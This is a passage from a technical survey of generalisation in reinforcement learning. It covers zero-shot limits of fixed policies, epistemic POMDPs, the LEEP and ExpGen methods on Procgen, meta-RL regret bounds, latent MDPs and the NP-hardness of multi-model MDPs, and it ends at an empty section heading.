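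Suppose that Weak Proximity holds with α = 0, the oracle is exact, and a wrong action at any state on the shared path reduces the average in step 4 by at least Δ. Once the averages are accurate to within Δ/2, the algorithm never leaves the shared path, so the shared policy doesn't need to be good elsewhere. With Δ = 0.1, four actions and 20 steps, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 1,600 tasks per step, or 130,000 episodes in total. In the tree, Δ is zero at the top, because a wrong turn still leads to a rewarded path in every task. In the building with temporary docks, Δ = 0.1 requires that a wrong turn leave the robot unable to reach any dock on at least a tenth of days.

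## Can a policy fixed in advance be near-optimal on an unseen task?

An agent can often carry what it has learned to a new task if one policy is good in every task. No such policy exists when tasks look the same at the start but have opposite best actions. Ye and colleagues use a single-step example to prove that, in this case, no policy fixed in advance can be near-optimal on every individual task.

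### Two levers

Suppose an agent gets one pull on one of two levers. In one task the left lever pays 1 and the right pays 0, and in the other task the payoffs are swapped. The tasks are equally likely, and the agent can't tell which one it faces. A policy that pulls left with probability *q* earns *q* in expectation in the first task and 1 − *q* in the second, so it averages ½ whatever *q* is. The best policy for each task earns 1, so any policy fixed in advance falls short of it by ½ on average.

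With more tasks the shortfall grows. Let task *i* have probability *p*ᵢ and its own paying lever, and let the policy pull that lever with probability *q*ᵢ. Its average reward is

$$\sum_i p_i q_i \le \max_i p_i,$$

which is at least 1 − max *p*ᵢ below the best. For ten equally likely tasks, that is 0.9. More training cannot reduce the shortfall, because the calculation holds even for an agent that knows every task and its probability.

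The agent fails here because it has to choose before it has any evidence. If it may pull ten times in each episode, it can pull left once, then stay with that lever if it gives a reward and switch if it does not. This policy earns 10 in one task and 9 in the other, which is near-optimal in both, while a policy that ignores the outcomes of its pulls averages only 5 across the two tasks. The first policy is still fixed in advance, since it does not change between episodes, but it has memory and can react to outcomes within an episode.

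### What training on many tasks can guarantee

Optimality in expectation is within reach. OMERM, the algorithm of Ye and colleagues that averages optimistic value estimates over the training tasks, needs a number of tasks of order

$$\frac{\log \mathcal{N}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here 𝒩 is the covering number of the policy class, which is the number of policies needed so that every policy in the class is very similar to one of them. Up to constants, this is the log *N* formula again, with training tasks in place of examples.

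For tabular policies, log 𝒩 is of order HSA, up to logarithmic factors. For the three-step corridor with five cells and two actions, that is 30, so an error of 0.1 takes about 3,000 training corridors, ignoring constants. For a smooth class of policies with *d* adjustable parameters, log 𝒩 is about *d*, so a small neural network with 100,000 parameters would need about 10 million training tasks for the same error. The guarantee is therefore no use for an agent trained on Procgen's 200 levels, although such an agent may still generalise.

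*Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives explicit constants for learning from fixed datasets. One of its methods, PERM, needs 392 log(6𝒩/δ)/ε² environments, as well as good data from each. For a thousand policies (𝒩 = 1,000), an error of ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, that is about 458,000 environments, compared with about 530 examples in supervised learning. Both numbers grow logarithmically with the number of policies, and the difference comes mostly from the constant.

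These guarantees cover only the weaker goal. In the one-pull example, every policy is optimal in expectation, including "always pull left", which earns nothing in half the tasks. Ye and colleagues also compare only policies that choose actions using only the current state and step. In the ten-pull version, a policy that earns 5 on average therefore meets their standard, although a policy with memory can average 9.5.

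*Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses an example with two environments and three actions to show why an offline learner also has to distinguish data from different environments. The data come from near-optimal behaviour in each environment, so the first and third actions appear only where they earn 1. The second action always earns 0 in the pooled data. But averaged across both environments, the first and third actions earn 0 and the second earns 0.5. A memoryless learner that relies on the pooled data therefore avoids the second action, which is the best on average.

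### A map the agent cannot yet read

*Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends revealing the hidden task by giving the agent the context as an input, so that it can act optimally in every environment and not just on average. This would solve the lever problem if each machine had a label that the agent could interpret. But an agent that has seen few tasks may not be able to interpret the labels of new ones.

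*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robotic zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the windows of all the enclosures, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map, which succeeds there 100% of the time. If the robot then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would work better, but it has been trained to follow the map.

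The map gives the answer, so nothing about the zoo is hidden, but the robot does not know how maps correspond to enclosures. Ghosh and colleagues show that this ignorance has the same effect as a hidden state, and they model it as a partially observable MDP (POMDP).

A POMDP consists of an MDP, a set of observations and a rule that determines which observation the agent receives in each state. The agent sees only the observations, and different states may produce the same one. Its policy therefore maps the history of observations, actions and rewards to the next action. An MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. In a POMDP, the best policy generally needs memory, and the best policy without memory may have to randomise its actions. Finding the best policy can also take an infeasible amount of computation.

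Ghosh and colleagues call their version the epistemic POMDP because its hidden part is what the agent does not know. It starts from a prior, which gives a probability to each MDP that might be the true one. Each MDP covers the whole collection of tasks. For example, it might represent one possible rule linking every map to an enclosure. The training data *D* turn the prior into a posterior, which gives more weight to the MDPs that fit the data. Each episode starts with a random draw of an MDP *M* from the posterior, and *M* stays fixed until the episode ends. The full state is the pair (*M*, *s*), but the agent sees only *s*.

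Their central proposition is that a policy's expected reward in this POMDP equals its expected reward at test time:

$$J_{\mathcal{M}^{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M)}\left[J_M(\pi)\mid D\right].$$

The left side is the policy's average reward in the epistemic POMDP, and *J_M*(π) is its average reward in *M*. The two sides are equal because both average the same rewards over the same posterior. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP is therefore also the best one to deploy, given the training data. But the equality requires a correct prior, and nobody can write down a prior over all possible video-game levels.

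### Why the best policy in training can fail

If one policy were optimal in every MDP that the posterior allows, the agent could follow it and ignore its uncertainty. Being optimal in almost all of them is not enough, as Ghosh and colleagues prove with an example of two MDPs and two actions. The action "stay" earns 0 in both MDPs, while "switch" earns 1 per step in one and loses a large amount in the other. If the loss is 200 and the bad MDP has probability 1%, always switching is optimal with probability 99% but averages −1.01 per step, twice the loss from choosing at random.

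This example depends on a very large loss. If the total reward of an episode always lies between 0 and 1, a policy that is optimal with probability 99% loses at most 0.01 on average.

The best action under uncertainty can also be one that isn't optimal in any of the possible MDPs. Suppose that "switch 1" earns 1 in the first MDP and −2 in the second, "switch 2" does the reverse, and "stay" earns 0 in both. If the two MDPs are equally likely, each switch averages −0.5 per step, so the best memoryless policy always stays. No vote among policies trained separately on the two MDPs would select "stay". An agent with memory can do better by trying one switch, which earns −0.5 on average, and then using the right one. Over ten steps, its total reward averages 8.5.

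### Guessing by elimination

Ghosh and colleagues tested the effect of uncertainty on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The agent sees one picture and guesses its category until it is right or has made 20 guesses, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. They trained the agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard method that fits a neural network to Q★.

The trained agent always repeats its first guess, because a policy that gets every training picture right the first time never needs a second guess. If its first guess on a new picture is wrong, it is therefore wrong 20 times. Ghosh and colleagues compared this agent with two others. One guesses at random after a first mistake, and the other works by elimination, trying categories from most to least likely. All three did equally well in training, but both alternatives did better on new pictures.

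In a rough calculation where the first guess is right 90% of the time, repeating that guess loses an average of 2 points per picture. Guessing at random after a mistake loses about 0.9. Ruling out each wrong guess loses 0.5, even if the classifier ranks the other nine categories no better than chance.

Elimination is the best policy for this game, given the agent's beliefs. An agent without memory cannot rule out its earlier wrong guesses, so its best policy is to guess each category with a probability proportional to the square root of its posterior probability. For two categories with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it should guess the more likely one 75% of the time. With no limit on guesses, it makes 0.6 wrong guesses on average, compared with 0.1 for elimination.

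Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere does not have this effect. Suppose the reward lies at either the far left or the far right of a tree 20 decisions deep, and the agent returns to the top after each miss. The best memoryless policy flips a coin at the top and then keeps going the same way, which finds the reward on half its attempts. If it also takes a wrong turn one time in ten at each later decision, its success rate falls to about 7%.

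*Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies similar reasoning to language models that check and revise their own answers. If the task is known, the best policy never has to revise, because correcting a mistake takes extra tokens. Exploring and revising can be worthwhile when the task is uncertain.

### What the agent has to remember

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove that some form of memory is unavoidable when two tasks require different actions in the same state. Suppose every near-optimal policy reaches that state at step *t* with probability at least ρ, and the right action there is better than the wrong one by at least Δ. If the agent loses at most ε in each task, the total variation distance between the contents of its memory in the two tasks is at least

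$$1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t}\,\Delta},$$

where γ is the discount factor. With ρ = 1, negligible discounting, Δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the distance is at least 0.8. Someone who inspected the memory could then identify the task at least 90% of the time. The result holds for any kind of memory, whether or not the agent keeps explicit probabilities.

ForkWorld tests the idea with a corridor that leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent is told which arm leads to its goal, but in half the tested conditions a hidden rule swaps the effects of "up" and "down". An agent that commits to one action at the fork succeeds half the time. A DQN agent without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, because it often failed to leave the fork before time ran out. Three agents with memory succeeded between 75% and 88% of the time.

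A memoryless agent that knew the rule succeeded every time. But a recurrent network, which has built-in memory, reached only 78% even when it was given the rule. Some of the memory agents' errors may therefore come from the difficulty of training them.

A simple classifier could not detect the rule from any agent's internal state on the agent's first visit to the fork, because the corridor contains no evidence about the rule. After an agent with memory had entered an arm and come back, the classifier identified the rule correctly at least 97% of the time.

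### LEEP and its results on Procgen

Ghosh and colleagues also proposed a training method, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). It approximates the posterior by drawing several random samples of the training levels, with replacement, and training one policy on each. The policies tend to agree where the training levels determine the best action and disagree elsewhere. A combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the policies gives it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If all the policies always go left in some situation, so does the combined policy. If some always go left and others always go right, it goes each way with probability 1/2. Training penalises each policy for differing from the combined policy.

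The theorem that justifies LEEP applies only if the penalty weight is large enough. With four ensemble members, rewards of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.999, which is usual on Procgen, the weight must be about 350,000. Ghosh and colleagues used a weight of 1, so the evidence for LEEP is experimental.

In 2021 they compared a four-member LEEP ensemble with PPO, a standard training method, on four Procgen games where earlier agents had generalised badly. They trained each agent on 200 levels and averaged the results over five runs. LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same on BigFish. When trained on only 50 levels of Maze, PPO ended up worse on new levels than an untrained agent, while LEEP did not. An ensemble without the penalty beat PPO but not LEEP.

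Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues later reran LEEP on more games and compared it with their own method, ExpGen, in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023). The table gives average scores on the 200 training levels and on new levels after 50 million training steps.

| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.5 / 5.8 | 9.8 / 6.8 | 9.7 / 8.3 |
| Heist | 8.0 / 2.5 | 6.9 / 4.4 | 9.6 / 6.9 |
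| BigFish | 14.2 / 3.8 | 8.8 / 5.5 | 6.0 / 6.0 |
| Dodgeball | 8.9 / 3.7 | 6.2 / 4.6 | 8.7 / 3.8 |
| Climber | 8.8 / 6.1 | 4.6 / 2.6 | 8.9 / 6.3 |
| Miner | 12.9 / 8.8 | 1.9 / 0.8 | 12.5 / 9.5 |

LEEP again beats PPO on new levels of the four original games. On Miner and Climber it does much worse, but it also does badly on the training levels, so the main problem there is learning the game at all. One possible cause is that LEEP's four policies share the same total number of training steps that PPO uses for one.

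ExpGen replaces LEEP's random choices with deliberate exploration. It trains ten policies to collect reward and another, with memory, to visit as many different states as possible. When enough of the ten agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it follows the exploring policy for a few steps and checks again. After 25 million training steps, ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for LEEP. When Zisselman and colleagues replaced the exploring policy with random actions, ExpGen solved only 62%.

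The exploring policy generalises unusually well to new levels. In Maze, its score was only 1.7% lower on new levels than on training levels, while the score of a reward-seeking policy was 38.8% lower. A likely reason is that a way of searching a maze can be reused in other mazes, unlike a route to the goal.

Memory alone does not produce this behaviour. Zisselman and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 128 mazes with invisible walls and goals. It solved 85% of them, but on new mazes it did no better than a random policy. It had apparently learned to recognise each training maze from the first few moves and recall the route.

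Exploration helps more in some games than in others. After 25 million steps, ExpGen scored 6.0 on new levels of BigFish, while IDAAC, which trains agents to ignore irrelevant visual details, scored 18.5. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) also reports significant gains on Procgen from a network that learns to ignore unnecessary relations between parts of the state. Zisselman and colleagues warn that exploration can be dangerous where a single wrong action does lasting harm.

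Agents can also learn to explore from demonstrations. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) compares agents that imitate experts who see the whole task with agents that imitate "blindfolded" experts, who lack some of the information and have to search for it. Both groups did about equally well on 200 training levels of Maze and Heist. On new levels, the agents that imitated blindfolded experts kept improving as training went on, while the others got slightly worse.

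Memory matters most when no single response suits all the tasks. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) tests domain randomisation, which trains one policy on many randomly varied versions of a task. This training was enough for a simulated walking robot but failed in an environment whose contexts did not overlap. Amago, an agent that is not told the context but remembers the episode so far, remained competitive in most environments, including some with non-overlapping contexts, though it used a much larger network than most of the other agents.

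## How much does earlier training save when the agent may practise on the new task?

An agent that may practise on the new task can learn it from scratch if it has to, so it does not depend on a policy fixed in advance. The benefit of earlier training is then the reduction in regret during practice. In the corridor whose dock may be at either end, for example, training can teach the robot which end to try first.

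### Perfect knowledge of the task distribution

Ye and colleagues proved that even if training teaches an agent the exact distribution of tasks, this knowledge may lower its long-run regret by at most a constant factor. Their tasks are machines with several levers, where each lever's average payoff can be any number from 0 to 1. They compare an agent that knows this distribution with UCB, a standard method that does not. UCB takes each lever's average payoff so far, adds a margin that shrinks as it pulls that lever more often, and pulls the lever with the highest total. As the number of pulls *K* goes to infinity, the informed agent's regret is at least a sixteenth of UCB's. This holds even for a very concentrated distribution, provided that its density is continuous and positive everywhere. Ye and colleagues conjecture that the true fraction could be arbitrarily close to 1.

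This is because training supplies a fixed amount of information, while the agent needs more as *K* grows. Suppose the right lever is better by 0.1 in one machine in a million, and the left lever is better by 0.1 in all the others. An informed agent can ignore the right lever for a million pulls and lose only 0.1 on average, while UCB is guaranteed to lose at most about 280 on average. Over ten billion pulls, ignoring the right lever loses 1,000 on average, while UCB's guaranteed limit is about 460. By then the informed agent has to test the right lever too, and the number of tests it needs grows with log *K*, as it does for UCB.

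The theorem doesn't rule out large savings over a realistic number of episodes. It also doesn't apply to a finite set of tasks, such as the two corridors, where the regret stops growing.

### A shortlist of policies

For a fixed number of episodes *K*, Ye and colleagues give an algorithm that uses training to draw up a shortlist of policies:

1. Sample a set of tasks and find a near-optimal policy for each.
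2. Estimate how much each of these policies earns in every sampled task.
3. Keep a small set of policies and note how much each should earn. For nearly every sampled task, the set must contain a policy that is near-optimal there and earns about the noted amount.
4. If the sample is too small for the shortlist to be reliable, double it and start again.

On the new task, the agent runs the policy with the highest noted reward. If the average reward differs from the noted one by more than chance would explain, the agent strikes that policy off the shortlist and tries the one with the next highest noted reward. If some entry on the shortlist fits the new task, the agent is very unlikely to strike it off. While that entry remains, the highest noted reward is at least about the best possible in this task, so a policy that earns its noted reward is nearly optimal.

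The regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{C}(D)\,K},$$

up to logarithmic factors and an extra term of C(*D*). Here C(*D*) is the size of the smallest set of tasks whose total probability exceeds 1 − 1/√*K*. The numbers of states and actions do not appear.

With 10,000 episodes, each with a reward of at most 1, the set of tasks must have a total probability above 0.99. If the most common task has probability 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on, seven tasks are enough, so C(*D*) is 7 and the regret bound is about 265, ignoring constants and logarithms. If 10,000 tasks are equally likely, C(*D*) is about 9,900 and the bound is about 9,950, close to the maximum possible regret of 10,000. Learning from scratch has a bound of order √(SAH*K*), or about 8,900 with 100 states, four actions and 20 steps. By these bounds, earlier training reduces regret more than thirtyfold in the first case and doesn't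 reduce it in the second. Training also needs on the order of C(*D*)*K* sampled tasks, which is 70,000 in the first case and 99 million in the second.

Ye and colleagues prove that no amount of training can improve much on this bound in the worst case. However, C(*D*) counts tasks rather than policies, so a thousand tasks with the same best policy count as a thousand, even though one entry on the shortlist would serve them all. Ye and colleagues leave open whether the bound can be improved to count policies.

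Earlier tasks can also help by revealing features that all the tasks share. *Beyond Task Diversity* (2025) considers a series of lever problems in which payoffs are linear in *d* features but depend on only *m* combinations of them, the same ones in every task. With *d* = 100, *m* = 5 and 100,000 tasks of a million pulls each, learning every task separately has a total regret of order 10 billion. An agent that knew the five combinations from the start would have a regret of about 0.5 billion. An agent that has to discover them is guaranteed a regret of at most about 5.7 billion, ignoring constants, so the guaranteed saving is less than half, even over 100,000 tasks.

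### Finding out which task it is

The robot in the two corridors needs only a few trips to find the dock, so a regret of order √*K* is far too pessimistic. Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that knows all M possible tasks exactly and only has to find out which one it is in. They assume that for any two tasks there is a state-action pair where the next-state probabilities differ by at least λ in total, and that the agent can easily reach that pair.

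They adapt an algorithm that Chen, Hu and colleagues proposed in 2022 for robots trained in randomised simulators. The agent takes two candidate tasks, goes to the state-action pair that best tells them apart, samples it many times and discards the less likely candidate. After M − 1 rounds one candidate remains, and the agent plays that task's best policy from then on. Since the agent doesn't yet know which task it is in, it doesn't know how to reach the informative state either, so it tries the route for each remaining candidate in turn. Up to M routes in each of M − 1 rounds give a factor of M² in the regret, which is at most of order

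$$\frac{H M^2 \log(MK)\,\log^2(SMK/\lambda)}{\lambda^4}.$$

This bound grows only with powers of log *K*, but it becomes useful only after many episodes. With ten tasks, 100 states, 20 steps and λ = 0.5, the bound is about 240 million after a million episodes, although the agent could lose at most 20 million in that time.

Mutti and Tamar conclude that one factor of M is unavoidable under this assumption. As in the lever problem of Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, each test may rule out only one candidate. Suppose one of a building's 100 doors is unlocked and leads to a reward, and a robot may try one door per day. The robot can tell any two of the 100 possible buildings apart by trying a door that is unlocked in one of them. But if all 100 are equally likely, it loses 49.5 days' reward on average, even if it trained in every one of them.

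Their own construction instead shows that it can be worth giving up reward for information. The agent chooses between two wings of a building. With 10,000 episodes and λ = 0.5, one door in the left wing always leads to the reward, and the others do 99% of the time. Doors in the right wing succeed either 91% or 66% of the time, in a pattern that depends on the task. The agent gets more reward in the left wing but learns very slowly there, so it should begin in the right wing. Each door there splits the tasks roughly in half, so an agent that chooses its doors well can identify one of 100 tasks in about seven rounds of tests. The locked doors are therefore the clearer example of linear growth in M.

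Mutti and Tamar give three conditions under which the agent can identify its task faster. The table shows the factor that replaces M², with an example for 10,000 tasks.

| Condition | What it requires | Factor | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation only | Some state-action pair tells any two tasks apart | M² | 100 million |
| Clusters | Some pair tells each of *G* clusters, with at most *B* tasks each, from all other tasks | *G*² + *B*² | 42,500 (*G* = 50, *B* = 200) |
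| Tree | Some pair splits any set of remaining candidates, with at most a share β on either side | log M / log(1/β) | 18 (β = 0.6) |
| Revealing policies | In every task, one of *I* known policies reaches each informative pair at least half the time | *I* | 5 (*I* = 5) |

The clusters and the tree also require the same policy to reach a given state in different tasks. Clusters never reduce the factor below M, because the condition requires the largest cluster to contain more tasks than there are clusters. The tree works like a game of twenty questions. A revealing policy could be as simple as switching on a torch before exploring dark terrain, but the agent has to discover it during training.

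*A Classification View on Meta Learning Bandits* (2025) gives a related lower bound for lever problems. With enough rounds, the regret is at least of order 1/λ² times a complexity measure of the set of tasks, up to logarithmic factors.

### When the task changes every episode

So far the new task has stayed the same during practice, so the agent could build up evidence about it. In a latent MDP, each episode takes place in one of M tasks, chosen at random, and the agent is not told which. A recommendation system faces this problem if each session brings a new user with unknown tastes. The agent must also learn what the tasks are from these unlabelled episodes. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) proved in *RL for Latent MDPs* that the agent may need at least on the order of (SA/M)^M/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best policy.

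Their construction has one secret "key" action at each step. With three tasks, it works as follows:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | Key continues, others fail | Key continues, others fail | Key pays 1 |
| Task 2 | All actions continue | Key fails, others continue | No reward |
| Task 3 | Key fails, others continue | Key continues, others fail | No reward |

An agent that fails gets nothing for the rest of the episode. At step 1, each action fails in exactly one of the three tasks. The key fails in task 3, and the other actions fail in task 1. At step 2, each action fails in exactly one of the two remaining tasks. Whichever actions it takes, the agent therefore fails with probability 1/3 at step 1 and, if it gets further, with probability 1/2 at step 2. As a result, every wrong sequence produces the same data.

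With ten tasks and four actions, there are about a million action sequences. Only one of them ever earns a reward, and only in one episode out of ten. Each task is deterministic and would be easy to learn by itself.

Kwon and colleagues then replace each state with a small tree of states, which raises the effective number of actions to about SA/M. With 100 states and four actions, the bound is about 40,000 for two tasks, 2.4 million for three and 10¹⁶ for ten, ignoring constants and the factor 1/ε².

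The problem becomes much easier if someone reveals the task at the end of each episode. In the example with ten tasks, an agent that fails at step 1 and is then told it was in task 1 knows that its action was not the key. It makes at most three wrong tries at each of ten steps, and task 1 comes up once in ten episodes, so about 300 episodes are enough. In general, the regret over K episodes is at most of order HS√(MAHK), up to logarithmic factors. Regret here is measured against the best plan that the agent's planning method could compute if it knew the tasks. The agent still has to act without knowing which task it is in.

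An agent can sometimes work out the task during an episode. Kwon and colleagues tested this on random sets of seven tasks with 15 states, three actions and 30 steps. An agent that started from a good model of the tasks did as well as one that was told the true task after each episode, but an agent that started from a poor model settled on a worse policy.

An episode must be long enough for the agent to identify the task. In *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) assume that any two of the M tasks differ by at least δ in total variation distance at every state-action pair. This is much stronger than Mutti and Tamar's condition, which requires a difference at only one pair. They prove that learning from polynomially many episodes requires each episode to last at least about log(M/ε)/δ² steps, and that slightly longer episodes are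 enough. With ten tasks and ε = 0.1, that is about 115 steps for δ = 0.2 and 460 for δ = 0.1, ignoring constants.

A weak hint at the start of each episode, such as partial information about a user, also removes the exponential dependence on M. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs*, assume that the agent could work out the mix of tasks from the frequencies of the hints, even if a single hint reveals little. Their algorithm first explores with policies that ignore the hint, then computes a policy that uses it. Over *K* episodes, its regret is of order *K*^(2/3), with factors polynomial in M. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee the usual √*K* regret with polynomial factors. For a million episodes, *K*^(2/3) is 10,000 and √*K* is 1,000.

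When the number of tasks M is small, learning is feasible even if the agent gets no labels or hints and the tasks may be arbitrarily similar. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) gave the first algorithm for this general case that needs a number of samples that does not grow exponentially with the horizon. The algorithm keeps every model of the M tasks that fits the data and looks for a memoryless policy for which two of these models predict different outcomes. It then runs episodes that switch between this policy and earlier ones at up to 2M − 1 points, sometimes with a random action at the switch, and discards the models that no longer fit. Statistics from 2M − 1 points in an episode are enough because if two mixtures of M tasks match on all such statistics, they also give the same distribution over whole episodes.

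The number of episodes is at most of order

$$\left(M^4S^6A^4H^7\right)^{2M-1}\frac{M^4H^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors and the logarithm of the number of possible models. For a fixed number of tasks this is polynomial in H, but the polynomial is enormous. With two tasks, ten states and two actions, it falls below 2^H/ε² only at horizons of around 300 steps.

### Preparing for many rewards

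Preparation takes fewer samples when the tasks share an environment. *Minimax PAC Bounds for Learning in Exogenous Contextual MDPs* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) counts separately the samples an agent needs before and after it receives a query. The tasks vary with a context that the agent sees before acting but cannot influence, such as the day's weather. With 100 controllable states, an effective horizon of 20 steps and an error of 0.1, evaluating a policy takes on the order of 80 million samples in advance and 40,000 per query. Neither number depends on how many contexts there are. If the agent already knows the rewards and transitions, it needs no samples after the query.

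An agent can also explore an environment before it has any reward to pursue. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, follow this exploration with *N* tasks that differ only in their rewards. For each task, the agent receives sampled rewards for the steps it has already taken and must find a near-optimal policy without exploring further.

Their algorithm, UCBZero, explores as if every reward were zero. It gives each state-action pair a bonus that shrinks as the agent visits it more often, and heads for wherever the total future bonus is largest. The agent therefore keeps returning to every state that it can reach with reasonable probability. After exploring, it replays the recorded steps with each task's rewards and computes a policy for that task. The number of episodes needed for all *N* tasks is at most of order

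$$\frac{H^5SA}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log N+\log\frac{SAHK}{p}\right),$$

where *K* is the number of episodes and *p* the permitted probability of failure.

With 100 states, four actions, 20 steps, ε = 1 out of a possible 20 and *p* = 0.05, the second logarithm is about 36. Going from one task to a thousand therefore raises the bound by about a fifth, and going to a million raises it by less than 40%. Learning the tasks separately would multiply the number of episodes by *N*. The saving comes from reusing data, as in supervised learning. The total is still about 46 billion episodes, ignoring constant factors.

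Zhang and colleagues prove that the log *N* factor is necessary, because with enough tasks some of the sampled rewards will be misleading by chance. If the agent receives the exact reward functions after exploring, on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes are enough for every possible reward function at once. This bound has a factor of S in place of log *N*, so it is smaller only when the number of tasks is more than exponential in the number of states.

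The tasks in Malik and colleagues' hidden-path tree also share all their transitions and differ only in their rewards, yet finding the shared policy takes exponentially many queries. This is consistent with UCBZero's bound, which grows in proportion to the number of states, because the tree has exponentially many states.

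## Can a problem need few samples and still be infeasible to compute?

An agent that knows its tasks completely needs no samples, but it still has to compute what to do. This is easy for one ordinary MDP. There is strong evidence that no feasible method exists for several MDPs at once, or for one whose state the agent sees only in part. The same is true of some tasks that the agent doesn't already know but could learn from few samples.

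### P, NP and reductions

In an MDP with 100 states, four actions and 20 steps, there are 4²⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign an action to each state at each step, but working backwards from the last step, as in the corridor, finds the best one with about 800,000 multiplications. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in time polynomial in the size of the input. Deciding whether any policy can earn at least 0.9 in a given MDP is in P if the input is a full table of rewards and transition probabilities.

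The class NP contains the problems in which every yes answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT. Its input is a formula made of clauses, such as "*x*₁ or *x*₂ or not *x*₃", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Checking an assignment is quick, but every known method of finding one that satisfies every clause takes exponential time in the worst case.

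RP lies between P and NP. A problem is in RP if a polynomial-time algorithm that makes random choices never answers yes wrongly, and answers yes with probability at least one half when yes is the correct answer. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than both P and RP, but nobody has proved it.

A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another. Suppose a reduction turns any 3-SAT formula into a task whose good policies reveal whether the formula has a solution. A fast method for finding good policies in such tasks would then give a fast method for 3-SAT. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it.

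### One policy for several known tasks

In *Multi-model Markov decision processes*, Steimle, Kaufman and Denton (2021) consider a designer who has several models of the same decision problem and wants one policy for all of them. Their case study is the treatment of blood pressure and cholesterol, where published models give different estimates of cardiovascular risk. The designer gives each model a weight and looks for the policy with the highest weighted average value. Such a policy is optimal in expectation over a task distribution that the designer knows exactly. Steimle and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard.

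A reduction from 3-SAT shows why. Give each variable a room, where the agent chooses "on" or "off", and turn each clause into a task. In the task for "*x*₁ or *x*₂ or not *x*₃", the agent visits rooms 1, 2 and 3 in turn. The episode ends with a reward of 1 as soon as the agent chooses "on" in room 1, "on" in room 2 or "off" in room 3. Otherwise the agent earns nothing. A policy that looks only at the current room assigns true ("on") or false ("off") to each variable, and its average reward is the share of clauses it satisfies. Some such policy averages 1 if and only if the formula has a solution, so finding the best one is at least as hard as 3-SAT, even though each task is easy by itself.

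Settling for a fairly good policy may not make the problem feasible to compute. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) proves that, even with episodes of three steps, it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed share above 7/8 of the best possible average reward. In the example with the rooms, an agent can get 7/8 on average without planning by tossing a coin in each room, because a clause with three different variables then fails for only one of the eight possible outcomes.

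The problem is this hard only if the tasks have different transitions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that tasks differing only in their rewards reduce to a single MDP whose rewards are the weighted averages of theirs. In one version of Malik and colleagues' hidden-path tree, the tasks differ only in this way. A designer who knew all the rewards could average them and work backwards to find the shared path, in time proportional to the number of states.

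This shortcut applies only to policies that don't react to the rewards they receive. In the lever problem with ten pulls, averaging the two tasks would make every policy appear to earn 5, but an agent that reacts to its rewards earns much more.

Designers can still look for good policies without a guarantee of finding the best one. Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, repeatedly adjust the weights of the models and improve the policy one part at a time. The policy never gets worse, but the method can stop at a local maximum, where a better policy exists but no change to a single part improves the current one. The method substantially outperformed earlier methods on several benchmark problems.

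### Policies with memory

Memory would make the example with the rooms easy. If no two clauses use the same three variables, the agent knows which clause it is in by the time it reaches the third room and can choose correctly there. In general, however, the best policy with memory is even harder to compute, because the agent faces a POMDP in which the task is hidden.

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that solving POMDPs is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and is probably larger, and PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest in it. The best policy to deploy is the optimal policy of Ghosh and colleagues' epistemic POMDP, so finding it may be infeasible even for a designer who could write down the prior.

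One reason for the extra difficulty is that a plan may need a separate instruction for every history. With two possible observations per step, there are about a million histories after 20 steps and 10¹⁵ after 50, so a good plan may be too long to write down or check. An agent that receives no observations doesn't need such a long plan. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) considers such an agent in *n* possible environments. The agent's best plan is a random mixture of at most *n* fixed action sequences, which is short enough to check, so the planning problem is in NP.

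Ordinary POMDPs remain hard to solve even when only short policies are allowed. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, finding the best short policy is complete for a class between NP and PSPACE. Even computing the expected reward of a single policy is hard, because it requires summing over exponentially many histories.

### A formula hidden in a learning problem

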